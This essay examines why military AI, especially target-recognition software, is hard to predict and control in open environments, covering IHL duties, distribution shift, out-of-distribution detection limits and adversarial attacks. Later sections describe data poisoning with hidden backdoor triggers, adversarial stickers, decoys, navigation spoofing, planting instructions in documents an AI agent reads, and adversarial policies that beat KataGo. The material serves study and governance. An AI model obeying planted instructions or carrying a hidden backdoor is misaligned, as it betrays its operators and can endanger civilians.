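# Controlling military AI in unpredictable environments, and what the difficulty means for governance

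## What it means to predict and control a military AI system

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists command and control, intelligence, logistics, training and drone autonomy among the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). A bad forecast of spare parts wastes money, but a fault in software that finds targets can kill civilians. That software has to work where roads flood, refugees move, cameras ice over and an enemy sets out decoys. Such a place is an open environment, where nobody can list or test beforehand every situation that may arise.

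Predictability is the degree to which people can say in advance what a system will do and what effects it will have. Controllability is the degree to which the people responsible for a system can direct, limit, correct and stop it under the conditions in which it is used. Both depend on the surroundings and the people involved as much as on the software.

### The systems, and what the law asks of their users

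An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a single legal definition, but most official definitions are similar to this one. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), writers most often cite the definition in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which negotiates on these weapons in Geneva, adopted a similar characterization in September 2026. A weapon "selects" a target when sensor data match a target description and the match triggers the weapon. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that machines do not decide or choose anything in the sense that people do.

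Autonomous weapons do not require AI. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a count of 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 were autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, mainly air defences, systems that shield tanks from incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions that hunt for radars. Most ran on simple rules, under live human supervision. The count dates from 2017, before the war in Ukraine brought a much wider range of such systems into use. Most definitions have not caught up with the change in technology. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* covers 12 definitions and finds that only two, the French and the Chinese, stress a capacity to learn or adapt. Most definitions therefore put a naval gun that fires at any fast incoming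 object in the same class as a drone guided by a neural network, although predicting what the gun will do is a very different problem from predicting what the drone will do.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. It may use the same recognition software as an autonomous weapon, but it sends a mistaken match to an analyst's screen instead of directly to a warhead. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, plans and carries out many steps towards a goal using software tools. If a staff officer asked for a plan of attack, for example, the agent might query databases, compare routes and draft the orders.

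A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot fire until a person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. According to the ICRC, stepping in requires continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working link or physical control, so a stop button alone is not enough.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, not the weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out the three duties that matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they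 anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets and minimize civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

All of these duties involve looking ahead. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* observes that the states that drafted them assumed a commander could understand a weapon's workings well enough to foresee the result. The weapon review, the legal check that states make of new weapons, rests on much the same assumption.

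In an invented example, a commander launches an autonomous weapon to search a square of ground 10 km on each side for enemy armoured vehicles. Of the 2,000 vehicles in the square, 20 (one in a hundred) are enemy armoured vehicles, all lawful targets at the moment of launch. The other 1,980 are cars, lorries, tractors and building machinery. The commander knows the type of target and the edges of the square, but not which vehicle the weapon will strike, or where, or when. Boulanin and colleagues treat the attack as beginning at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, whether or not the sensors have found it yet. A lorry travelling at 30 km/h crosses the square in 20 minutes, so an hour-old picture of the area may show quite different vehicles from those there now.

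### Reliable, predictable, understandable

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended function under stated conditions. In the example, a reliable weapon finds nearly all of the 20 and passes over nearly all of the 1,980, flight after flight. Because reliability depends on the stated conditions, *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* treats it as a guide to particular uses of a weapon, which seldom supports a judgment of the weapon as a whole.

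A system can be reliable without being predictable. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, which is highly reliable because it goes off whenever something heavy enough presses on it. Its mechanism is also predictable, which the ICRC calls predictability in the narrow sense. But those who lay the mine cannot know who will step on it or when, so it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns its consequences. A loitering munition that homes in on radars has the same properties.

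The same is true of the armoured-vehicle search, even with perfect recognition. Suppose the weapon carries one warhead and strikes the first armoured vehicle it meets, and three of the 20 vehicles stand beside inhabited houses. If the weapon is equally likely to meet any of the 20 first, the chance of a strike next to an inhabited house is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent, without any malfunction.

The reverse case, a weapon that is unreliable but predictable, is more familiar. If old ammunition has a well-measured dud rate of one in five, gunners can predict the effect of a large salvo quite well and fire more rounds to make up for the duds.

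Understandability is the degree to which people can grasp how and why a system produces its output. A mine is very easy to understand, but understanding it does not help anyone foresee its victims. A deep neural network can be predictable even when people do not understand it. For example, a network that sorts lorries from cars at a fixed gate with constant lighting may build up a steady record of accuracy, although no one can trace how it reaches a given answer. People can use that record to predict how it will perform as long as conditions at the gate stay the same. Engineers can fit a simpler, readable model to imitate the network, but *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) explains that such a model only approximates the original and that some scholars regard what it provides as an "ersatz understanding".

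Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of predictability in military AI, distinguishes two things people may be trying to predict. The first is whether a system will perform its task as well in use as it did in testing. The second is what it will do, and with what effects, in a particular operation. UNIDIR (2021) called these senses "technical" and "operational" at a meeting held alongside the GGE. If a weapon detected 95 per cent of armoured vehicles in trials and continues to detect 95 per cent in the field, its performance is predictable. But the trial result does not show which vehicles it will detect in a particular operation, where they will be or who will be near them.

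This does not quite match the ICRC's pair of terms. Narrow predictability concerns the process inside the machine, and the neural network over the gate lacks it even though it performs as expected. Calling a weapon "predictable" can therefore mean that engineers know how it works, that its error rate is stable, or that a commander can foresee the outcome of a particular attack. IHL depends most directly on the commander's foresight, which is also the hardest of the three to achieve.

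Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that predictability and understandability both vary with the environment and the user's capacity to understand the system, and that neither is universally measurable. A certificate of predictability would therefore have to state which users and environments it covers.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes a more relaxed view. It argues that an anti-tank weapon sent into an area with heavy construction vehicles may hit some of them, but that this failure is fairly predictable. Whether an attack is lawful then depends on the commander's choice to use the weapon there, given the risk to civilians and the alternatives, and the possibility of error does not make the weapon itself unlawful. This seems right for weapons that respond to a simple physical signature, but only if the commander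 knows which look-alikes are in the area and the weapon confuses the objects that a person would expect it to confuse. The ICRC doubts that image-recognition networks meet the second condition, because they make mistakes that no human would.

### From the machine to the team

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute in London, call this difficulty the "predictability problem". They define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, and they include correct outcomes in the problem as well as errors. They argue that design, development and deployment involve so many choices that no one can account for every source of error. Even if every error could be removed, a deployed system might still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that no one could have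 foreseen at deployment. One example would be a weapon striking an armoured vehicle that exactly fits its target profile while the crew is climbing out to surrender.

If the machine cannot be made fully predictable, governance can also address what the people around it do, and Taddeo and colleagues accordingly recommend that it centre on the human-machine team. Two units might receive the same target-recognition software. In one, the operators have trained with it for months, know that it mistakes combine harvesters for tanks in low sun, and have three minutes to review each alert. In the other, the operators received the software last week and have ten seconds. A commander can foresee much more of what the experienced unit will strike, even though the code is the same. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference, including any automation bias, the tendency of people to accept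 a machine's output without checking it enough. They therefore call for shared standards on how such teams are composed and for audits of the teams themselves. The drawback is that the team being assessed changes with every new crew and every software update.

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, describes predictability as a spectrum whose extremes rarely occur in practice. It weighs unpredictability against the harm that could result, so a highly unpredictable component may be acceptable if its impact is negligible. It also notes that hardware limits what a system can do unexpectedly. A weapon with one warhead and an hour of fuel can make at most one bad strike, somewhere within an hour's flight.

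### Two meanings of control

Control engineers call a system controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The state x is a list of n numbers describing the system, and the inputs u are quantities that an operator or computer can vary. In the simplest models, the state changes according to x' = Ax + Bu, where x' is the rate of change of x, the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and the matrix B describes how the inputs affect it. Such a system is controllable exactly when the matrix formed by placing B, AB, A²B, ..., A^(n-1)B side by side has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state immediately, and those of AB are the directions into which the system's own motion then carries that push. Powers of A beyond n-1 add no new directions.

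A cart on a track has position and speed as its state, and a motor sets its acceleration. B = (0, 1) because the motor acts on speed, and AB = (1, 0) because speed then changes position. These two directions are independent, so the rank is 2 and the operator can bring the cart to any position at any speed. If two vehicles on a road instead follow a single broadcast speed command u, each position changes at the rate u, so A is zero, B = (1, 1) and AB = (0, 0). The rank is 1 rather than the required 2, so the operator can move the pair along the road but can never change the gap between them.

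The test assumes that somebody knows A and B and that x contains everything important. Engineers have methods that tolerate errors in the model, but these generally need a limit on the size of the errors. In an open environment, engineers have neither the model nor the limit. For the weapon over the square, x would have to include 2,000 vehicles, their drivers' plans, the weather and whatever the enemy tries next. The rank of a matrix also doesn't show who holds the controls or which reachable states would be lawful, so a drone whose flight dynamics pass the test can still fly to the wrong lorry.

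In the governance sense, control belongs to the people responsible for an attack, and either control or prediction can exist without the other. Gunners can predict where a shell will land but cannot call it back. Engineers on a closed range may have little idea what an experimental robot will do next and still control it, because they can cut its power before it reaches anyone. Outside the range, control depends heavily on prediction. According to the ICRC, a supervisor must know how the system will behave to judge when to intervene, which requires a predictable environment.

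Control can also fail when some people know the machine's limits. The philosophical paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* describes programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one both understands its limits and expects to answer for the result.

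Boulanin and colleagues hold that the law requires enough control for the user to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them. They group the ways to achieve this into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, on the environment, and on the interaction between human and machine. The commander in the example could cut the search area from 100 square kilometres to 4 and set the weapon to shut down after ten minutes. If traffic is evenly spread, the smaller area would contain about 80 vehicles instead of 2,000. Troops could close the roads to civilians first, and a radio link could let an operator see each target and refuse it. These steps reduce the number of things the recognition software can get wrong, or give someone a chance to catch its mistakes, without improving the software itself.

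The experts Boulanin and colleagues consulted at a 2019 workshop agreed on these measures as a minimum but disagreed about how long they would be necessary. Some saw the measures as a response to immature technology and thought armies could relax them as the weapons improved. Others held that IHL requires the people who carry out an attack to make judgements of context and value, so the measures would have to stay however good the weapons became at recognition.

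## Why recognition fails in unfamiliar conditions

Whether armies can ever relax those measures depends partly on how well recognition software works in conditions unlike those it was trained on. To build the software, developers collect images, label each one ("tank", "lorry", "no vehicle") and adjust millions of numbers inside a neural network until its average error on those images is as low as possible. They then measure its accuracy on a test set, usually images held back from the same collection, and fix the numbers before anyone uses the software. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, point out that developers extrapolate from this result on the assumption that later data will resemble the training data. The procedure does not test that assumption. The average can also hide a weakness. If 2 per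 cent of the images show snow, a network can fail on half of those and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Sometimes only the appearance of objects changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Snow, a different camera or a steeper angle, for example, changes the pixels in an image of a tank. Sometimes each class looks the same but becomes more or less common, as when developers train a model on equal numbers of tanks and lorries and the army then uses it to search a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. Sometimes the meaning of a cue changes, as when a civilian truck looks the same as it did last month but now carries soldiers. Stadelmann and colleagues give the reverse case, in which software correctly matches a site's features to earlier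 hostile activity but misleads its user because the site has since become a civilian supply point.

People and databases can also fail when the meaning of a place changes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Iran war, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reported that the building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Former military officials blamed outdated, human-curated data rather than AI, although the Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. If they are right, better image recognition would not have helped, because the error was an outdated label on a set of coordinates.

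### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do in a new place. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it reads:

ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the classifier, ε_train(h) is its error rate in the training domain, and ε_use(h) is its error rate in the domain of use. The distance d between the two domains is defined relative to the family of classifiers to which h belongs. Two classifiers in the family may disagree at one rate on training images and at another on images from the place of use. Half of d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair in the family. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier in the family could achieve.

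The proof compares h with that best joint classifier. Half the distance limits how much more often the two can disagree in the new place than in training, and λ accounts for the joint classifier's own errors. In a hypothetical case, if the training error is 2 per cent, half the distance is 15 points and λ is 3 per cent, the error in use is at most 20 per cent, though it may be far lower. For a very flexible family of networks, the limit can exceed 100 per cent, which makes it uninformative.

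Engineers can estimate the distance without any labels. They train a second classifier to tell training images from images of the place of use, and the more easily it separates them, the larger the distance. This requires images that reflect the weather, sensors and traffic at the time of use. Before deployment, an army has at best a sample from earlier reconnaissance, and in an open environment it cannot know how well that sample represents the conditions the system will meet. Estimating λ is harder still because it requires correct labels from the place of use. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, presents a related bound with separate terms for changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean.

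*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can guarantee success without either labelled examples from the place of use or further assumptions. In one of its examples, the training points lie at odd steps along a line and all have the label 0, while the points in use lie at even steps and all have the label 1. No point has two labels, and the two sets interleave so finely that the distance between them is almost zero for classifiers that cut the line in two. Yet the classifier that fits the training data perfectly labels practically everything 0, so it is wrong about nearly every point in use. Real images are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that two collections of images can look alike by the standard measure while the labels in one are a poor guide to the labels in the other.

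### Rare targets and false alarms

The bound applies to overall error, which combines missed targets and false alarms. The two are very different for an attacker, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false detections when targets are rare.

In the invented search from the previous section, 20 of the 2,000 vehicles in the square are enemy armoured vehicles. If the software detects 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 1,980, it produces about 19 true detections and 20 false ones. Only about half of its detections are right, even though it has classified 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. If dust and low sun then reduce the detection rate to 80 per cent and raise the false alarm rate to 5 per cent, it produces 16 true detections and 99 false ones. About 14 per cent of its detections are now right, although its overall accuracy has fallen only from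 99 to 95 per cent.

| Conditions | True detections | False detections | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in trials: 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| Detection alone falls to 80% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| False alarms alone rise to 5% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| Both change | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| As in trials, but 1,000 of the 2,000 vehicles are enemy | 950 | 10 | 99% |

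If p is the share of vehicles that are targets, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of detections that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). With p at one in a hundred, f is multiplied by 0.99 and t by only 0.01, so the extra false alarms cause almost all of the fall in that share. The last row has the same software and image quality as the first. A trial with equal numbers of tanks and lorries would therefore give a commander a very misleading idea of how far to trust a detection on a road where tanks are rare.

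At the shifted rates, a weapon that carries one warhead, meets the vehicles in random order and strikes the first one it flags has an 86 per cent chance of hitting something other than an enemy armoured vehicle.

### How large the drops are

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground by day or night in any weather. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) found that vehicle recognition in SAR images became far less accurate in unfamiliar scenes. Shaya trained a standard image network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in two simple scenes, one of sandstone and one of bare soil. On images from those scenes that were not used in training, the network named the right model 96.8 per cent of the time. In factory, urban and woodland scenes, its accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

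To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. Accuracy was still 75.6 per cent in the training scenes but only 6.9 per cent in the new ones, so the ground around a vehicle was a clue to its model, but only in the training scenes. A network that saw only the vehicle did somewhat better in the new scenes, at 30.8 per cent. Background therefore explains part of the drop, but most of the drop remains without it. The same problem affects MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. Networks now score about 99 per cent on it, and Shaya's network still scored 73.3 per cent with the vehicle removed.

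Accuracy also falls as the viewing angle moves further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect the radar most strongly.

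Detection in infrared images can worsen in a similar way, even when the task is only to find vehicles, not identify them. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on infrared images from three drone datasets. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and draws more accurate boxes. The detector scored 63.3 on held-back images from the same datasets and 50.8 on a new dataset with a similar view. It scored 25.6 on another new dataset, filmed by a drone from only 5 to 20 metres up.

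Changing the camera can be enough to make a detector perform worse. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. On images from the first camera, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.690 out of 1, while one trained on the second scored 0.459. On images from the second camera, using the detector trained on the first caused a negligible loss (0.614 against 0.625), so the effect depends on the direction of the switch, even between two known cameras. The cameras also differed in viewpoint, so not all of the loss comes from the hardware. In a separate dataset, the detector missed 38 per cent of drones when their temperature made them stand out from their surroundings and 65 per cent when it did not. It missed 12 per cent of drones against water and 68 per cent against urban areas.

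*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports older results in which the performance of two widely used detectors fell by 30 and 50 per cent when researchers moved them from ground-level photographs to aerial ones.

All these tests used research datasets, and armed forces may hold better data. Few accuracy figures for fielded systems are public. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven, the US military's main targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The platform has probably changed a good deal since then.

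### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

A drop in accuracy would matter less if the software gave a warning when it happened. The best-known case in which it did not is a US Air Force test from 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test, of an experimental target-recognition program, in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried in its news digest that December. The program first used a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. With the second sensor, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

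Simpson gave no figure for the program's accuracy in good conditions, though the 90 per cent can be misread as one. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed at once, so we cannot tell from the test which of them caused the failure. The public account is also only one official's summary. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

Software is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the detections it scores at 90 per cent are right. The Air Force program's confidence and accuracy differed by 65 percentage points. Engineers can often correct general overconfidence by comparing scores with results on labelled images and rescaling the scores. The correction holds for images like those they used. In the vehicle search, a score of 99 per cent would be accurate in the trial, which had equal numbers of enemy and other vehicles, but detections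 with that score would be right only 49 per cent of the time in the square. Engineers who knew the proportion of enemy vehicles in the square could recalculate the score. Even then, calibration describes groups of detections and does not show which ones are wrong. Software that gave every vehicle in the square a 1 per cent chance of being an enemy would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish enemy vehicles from the others.

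A typical detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an image lies from the training images and passes anything beyond a threshold to a person. This can catch an iced-over lens, or a boat in front of software trained on lorries. It is much less likely to catch an unfamiliar lorry that resembles a familiar one. It also misses changes in how common each class is, because no single image looks odd, and changes in what an image means, because the image itself looks the same. Stadelmann and colleagues add that if movement patterns shift a little each week, software that flags only sharp departures from the norm may never raise an alert, although an experienced analyst might worry.

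Ordinary recognition software has no such detector and must choose among the classes it has. Shaya tested what happens when a reference library covers most vehicles at a given angle but lacks a few. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing vehicles was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when the library had no vehicles at all at that angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the missing vehicles' images to vehicles that the library did cover, apparently because it had learned to associate the look of the angle with those vehicles. It scored 69 per cent on the covered vehicles, so a user might have thought it competent at that angle. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard that does not depend on the image. The radar's angle is always known, so the software can compare it with the nearest library entry for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large.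 This would help with unfamiliar angles, but not with causes of failure that nobody records.

No general detector of unfamiliar inputs can be guaranteed to work. Training data contain no examples of the unfamiliar, so the detector would have to work for whatever unfamiliar data turned up. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and under some conditions even when they do not. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the second result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that a lack of overlap is not enough by itself to make a guarantee possible, however many training examples the method requires and whatever kind of detector it produces. Any finite set of familiar examples fits infinitely many possible boundaries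 between the familiar and the unfamiliar.

These theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible case, but a particular detector may still work well on a particular road. Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks, and they prove that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. Fang and colleagues likewise recommend different detectors for different settings. In war, that fixed distance is hard to count on, because civilian and military lorries may come from the same factory and an enemy has every reason to make unfamiliar objects look like familiar ones.

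### Strange errors, and how far more data helps

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that errors that look senseless to people can still follow from how a model is trained. Training produces a function that returns the most probable answer given the training data. The answer is usually good where the data contains many similar examples, but the function also returns an answer where there are few, and there the data does little to constrain it. Because training favors any pattern that lowers the error, the model may also rely on one that a person would consider irrelevant. Stadelmann and colleagues cite a language model that was given a version of an old riddle stating that the surgeon is the boy's father. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the right answer to the version that is far more common on the web.

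Shaya's radar results fit this argument well. It makes sense for a network to identify a lorry by the ground beside it when the ground was informative in the training scenes. An engineer who understands this can predict the kind of error and check for it by blanking out the vehicles. But the commander needs to know which vehicles the weapon will confuse tomorrow. A commander can look out for construction vehicles that resemble tanks, but a list of look-alikes would not help if the network's mistakes depended on gravel. The argument therefore helps explain errors and makes their kind foreseeable to some extent, but it does not provide the foresight about a particular attack that IHL depends on.

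One reply, close to Simpson's own view, is that such errors come from limited training data, and that larger and more varied data will narrow the gap. Good evidence supports this. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the new locations to the training data, scores rose from 50.8 to 67.5 on the similar dataset and from 25.6 to 52.3 on the distant one. Even ordinary colour photographs of those places, converted to grey, raised the scores to 59.3 and 33.7. In tests by Lenhard and colleagues, the score on one dataset ranged from 0.131 to 0.747 depending on the training data, but only from 0.648 to 0.759 depending on the network.

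The variety of training data seems to matter more than the amount. *More with Less* (2026) describes a model for satellite and aerial images that kept improving on most tasks with three or more varied sources of training data. On a task with a single source, it levelled off after a gain of 4 per cent, and on one with two similar sources, it improved at first and then fell below its starting point. *FlyAwareV2* (2025) reports that drone-view models trained on a single kind of weather fitted it too closely, while models trained on varied towns, flying heights and weather generalised better. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), Wickrema, Mace and colleagues trained models on more than a quadrillion pixels of satellite imagery, sampled for variety. Performance kept improving up to a million full images, with diminishing returns, but models with up to 1.8 billion parameters did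 little better than models with 86 million.

Shaya, however, found that a radar model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored only 16.8 per cent in the new scenes and relied on the background more than the ordinary network did. This was one model with one training recipe, so the result suggests that a large dataset isn't always enough, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from varied data. Lenhard and colleagues found that 43 per cent of the training images in one dataset had buildings behind the drone, yet the detector still missed 64 per cent of the drones in such scenes. Developers can also lose the benefit of varied data through later tuning. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a weapon trained on many landscapes but repeatedly tuned on European test grounds may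 do poorly in the tropics.

The largest gains in the infrared experiments came from images of the place of use, as the error bound would suggest. An army that can fly cameras over an area before an attack can collect such images of its roads, buildings and ordinary traffic, but it will find enemy equipment much harder to photograph. Defense One contrasts this with driverless cars, whose developers can film pedestrians from every side, whereas few people get to film Russian or Chinese missiles that way. Artificial images fill some of the gap. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that adding artificial weather and seasons to the training data reduced both missed drones and false alarms, but real images of drones in bad weather remain too scarce to check this thoroughly.

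On balance, more training data helps with changes in appearance that somebody can record or simulate in time. It helps much less with other kinds of shift. If tanks are rarer than they were in the trials, a current estimate of how many are in the area will improve a commander's forecast more than another million pictures of tanks. If a truck has started to carry soldiers, or a barracks has become a school, older pictures will only reinforce the wrong label, and the commander needs recent intelligence about that truck or building.

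## How an adversary causes failures on purpose

Varied training images and recent intelligence help when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the software. But an enemy that knows software is searching for its vehicles will change conditions deliberately and keep the changes that work. Puscas's UNIDIR report *AI and International Security* therefore separates safety risks, where failures are unintended, from attacks on how a system learns or acts.

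### Average error and worst-case error

Developers usually report an average. Let x be an image, y its correct label and h the classifier, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss, averaged over images drawn at random from the test conditions, is:

average loss = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

An opponent can also change the image by some δ, chosen from a set Δ of changes within its means, such as a coat of paint. The loss then becomes:

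worst-case loss = E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

For each image, the opponent picks the most damaging change from Δ, the set of changes it is allowed to make. Worst-case error therefore depends on Δ, and a figure for it means little unless it comes with a list of the allowed changes.

In the invented search for 20 enemy armoured vehicles among 2,000, suppose the enemy can choose from 50 paint patterns. The software detects 97 per cent of vehicles in 49 of the patterns and 5 per cent in the other. A trial that picks patterns at random gives a detection rate of about 95 per cent. If the enemy finds the weak pattern and paints all its vehicles that way, true detections fall from 19 to 1. The roughly 20 false alarms among the other vehicles remain, so about 95 per cent of detections are now wrong. Camouflaging the armoured vehicles can therefore put civilians in more danger if the force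 using the software keeps trusting it.

The error bound from the previous section doesn't help much here, because the enemy can increase the distance between training and use after developers have finalised the software. According to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), validating a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves with an adversary present. That is slightly too strong, since software that fails in normal conditions is unlikely to do better under attack. But a system that scores 95 per cent in trials could score 94 per cent or 5 per cent in the worst case.

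### Where an enemy can interfere

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has mapped the points where an adversary can attack an AI system. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) includes the surroundings, sensors, data feeds, training database and the model itself among them. Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model.

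Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the model makes errors that suit the attacker. An enemy might break into the database or stage scenes for the cameras that collect the data. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, so the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in the image. An ordinary test set does not contain the trigger, so the model's average accuracy on it can still be excellent.

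Once the model is in use, an enemy can change what the sensors record. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that someone who knows the algorithm can sometimes design a sticker that makes software miss an object or label a tank as a school bus. Decoys are an older method and require no knowledge of the algorithm. If the enemy in the example sets out 60 decoys that the software flags as often as real armoured vehicles, the software produces 57 more false detections, and the share of detections that are correct falls from 49 to 20 per cent. Most of those mistakes would waste a warhead and harm nobody, unless the decoy stood beside an inhabited house.

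An adversary can jam satellite navigation by overwhelming the signal with noise, or spoof it by replacing the signal with a false one. Spoofing can be worse for control because the receiver may report a wrong position without warning. If a weapon relies on satellite navigation to stay inside its 10 km square, a 3 km position error moves the whole square by that distance, perhaps over a town that the commander had excluded.

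An enemy can jam the communication link to cut off the operator who might have refused a target. If an agent reads documents and messages, an enemy can also plant instructions in them. An enemy may probe a system to learn how it works or to build a copy, which it can use to test attacks in private until one succeeds.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

The clearest experiments on this kind of rehearsal come from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by playing it against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker could run positions through KataGo's neural network but had no access to the network's internal parameters.

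The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo did not search through possible continuations before each move. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing prematurely and trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and fail to save it from capture. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of games.

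Both attackers played Go badly, and human amateurs could beat them. The second attacker's method also worked against other superhuman programs without retraining, and human experts learned to use it themselves.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that this version never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. This extra training used 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. They also tested two other defences, one trained through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and one built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. New attackers still won a large share of games against all three defences at high search settings.

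| Program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on hand-built positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the nine-round defence, won 81 per cent of games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

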